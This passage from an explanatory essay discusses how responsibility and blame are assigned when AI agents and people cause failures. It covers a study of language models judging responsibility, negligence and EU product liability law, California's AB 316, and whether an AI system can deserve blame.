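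The difference is who has the duty, and it seems to matter that only one agent has it. In another version of the experiment, instructing every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Managers use a similar principle in charts of who does what. Cranefield and Oren describe one common type, in which several people can be responsible for an activity but only one is accountable for it.

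### Language models as judges of responsibility

If language models are to investigate failures, it matters whether they judge responsibility as people do. In October 2026, Yu, Kong and colleagues tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order, injuring the workers. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

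The stories in Yu and colleagues' study vary in whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, knew or should have known what would happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The last two factors correspond to the strategic and normative components of responsibility. They treat causation as background and do not test it separately.

The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same rating as human experts 58% of the time. A much simpler language model that Yu and colleagues had trained on such questions did so 43% of the time for responsibility and 32% for blame. The experts were two psychologists, who agreed on 86.8% of the questions. The researchers kept only those questions, so the models' errors are on cases where both experts gave the same answer. The models might do worse on disputed cases, where it would also be hard to say what the right answer was.

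Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activations of five small open models. They found directions that correspond to the five factors, then shifted the activations along them to see whether the ratings changed. Strengthening the direction for duty or deliberate action reliably raised the ratings of responsibility and blame in all five models. The direction for being able to prevent the harm had the least consistent effect.

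The experiment suggests that small models respond more reliably to a person's duty than to what the person could have done. A model with that tendency, if used to investigate failures, might blame a robot for not lifting an object when its broken arm made the lift impossible. The experiment did not examine the larger models that developers would use for such investigations, and they may not have the same tendency.

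### What the law asks

In many legal systems, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Duty and reasonable care belong to the normative component. For causation, courts usually start with the but-for test and relax it in some cases with several sufficient causes. They also generally limit liability to the kinds of harm the defendant could have foreseen.

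The law has no separate test of whether the defendant could have prevented the harm, but the question comes up when a court asks what reasonable care would have changed. The court then treats other people's actions as fixed and considers only acceptable alternatives to what the defendant did. It might therefore hold neither of the two drivers at the junction liable for their collision.

The law also differs from the formal definitions in who can be responsible. A court looks for a person or company to pay compensation, such as a manufacturer that did not test the detector, rather than ordering the detector or a driving assistant to pay.

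Under product liability, it matters less which part failed. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. If a car does not brake for an obstacle, its manufacturer can be liable whether the detector or the assistant was at fault.

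The EU's AI Act sets duties, which a company can breach without harming anyone. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for such breaches.

### Missing models and incomplete records

Critics can object that the formal definitions need information nobody has. Every causal test requires a model of what would have happened otherwise, and the experts who disagreed about failed runs did not share one. Parker and colleagues add that to determine whether an agent could have prevented an outcome, given what the others did, one needs complete knowledge of everyone's strategies. They consider this a very strong demand, especially when some agents are human.

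Keeping better records is a partial answer. Cranefield and Oren recommend that an agent record, for each decision, the relevant state of the world, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. TraceElephant shows that more complete records help. But no record can include everything, and an agent that works for several clients may have to keep some information private.

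Another approach is to re-run the system with one decision changed. But language models can respond differently each time, so one successful re-run does not show that the change would have prevented the original failure. An investigator would need many re-runs and would get a probability rather than a clear yes or no.

Courts have to decide cases even when the evidence is incomplete, so the law has rules about which party bears the uncertainty. Under the Product Liability Directive, if a company fails to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives companies a reason to hand over their records. It can also make a company liable for a product that was not defective, so a finding of liability under this rule does not establish a defect.

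Developers can also avoid some of the problem by assigning duties in advance, as in the contract between the two package-lifting robots.

### Blaming the agent instead of the developer

A more political worry is that blaming a software agent lets the people behind it escape blame. The formal definitions can allow this because they assign responsibility only to agents in the model. If an investigator includes the eight coders and the project manager but leaves out the company that set up the team, the definitions cannot hold the company responsible. Cranefield and Oren deliberately leave aside how companies develop and deploy AI systems, although the humans in their earthquake example must answer for their decisions.

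Dividing responsibility into shares can also favour a company that uses many agents. Suppose a company's program and a human operator could each have prevented an accident alone. The Shapley value gives each a share of 1/2. Now suppose the company replaces the program with three agents, all of which would have had to act differently to prevent the accident, while the operator could still have prevented it alone. The operator's share rises to 3/4 and the three agents' combined share is 1/4, although the company has no less control than before. To avoid this, an investigator could treat all the agents that one company controls as a single agent.

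Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was not foreseeable or point to the fault of others. Tracing a failure to a particular agent can therefore provide evidence about how the harm happened, but it does not by itself excuse the company that built or used the agent.

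This reply works only if someone can identify the developer or operator and hold them accountable. It is less reassuring when agents from many firms interact and each firm can truthfully say that its own agent followed instructions.

### Can an AI system deserve blame?

A detector can pass the causal and strategic tests, so they do not show whether an agent is a suitable target for blame. Braham and van Hees's agency condition is stricter, but they do not say which AI systems meet it. Any correctly running program meets Beckers's control condition, which is much weaker than the control philosophers usually require of people.

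Cranefield and Oren report two philosophical views of responsibility that would probably lead to different conclusions about whether an AI agent can be responsible. On one view, an agent is responsible if it is appropriate to respond to its conduct with attitudes such as resentment. Many people would find it odd to resent a program. On the other view, an agent is responsible for an action if the action is connected to the agent's capacity to evaluate reasons in a way that makes it fair to ask the agent for a justification. A language-model agent that weighs options and explains its choices seems a better candidate for responsibility on this view, though its explanation may not describe what produced the action.

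Being able to judge responsibility is not enough either. A model could agree with the human experts on all of Yu and colleagues' questions and still not care about the people in the stories.

Much of accountability does not depend on whether an AI system can deserve blame. In the earthquake example, a drone crashes because its battery check did not account for the cold, and the operator sends all the drones a better formula without anyone having to decide whether the drone was to blame. Tracing an error to a verifier, appointing a safety lead and making a company pay compensation do not require that decision either.

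Sanctions are more difficult. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it is accountable, in order to avoid a sanction. This can work even if the agent doesn't deserve the sanction, as long as its designers have given it goals that the sanction affects. But such a sanction is a way to control the agent's behaviour, and it would be justified only if it worked better than correcting the program. Punishing an agent because it deserves to suffer for what it did would require that it can properly be blamed, and perhaps also that it can suffer.
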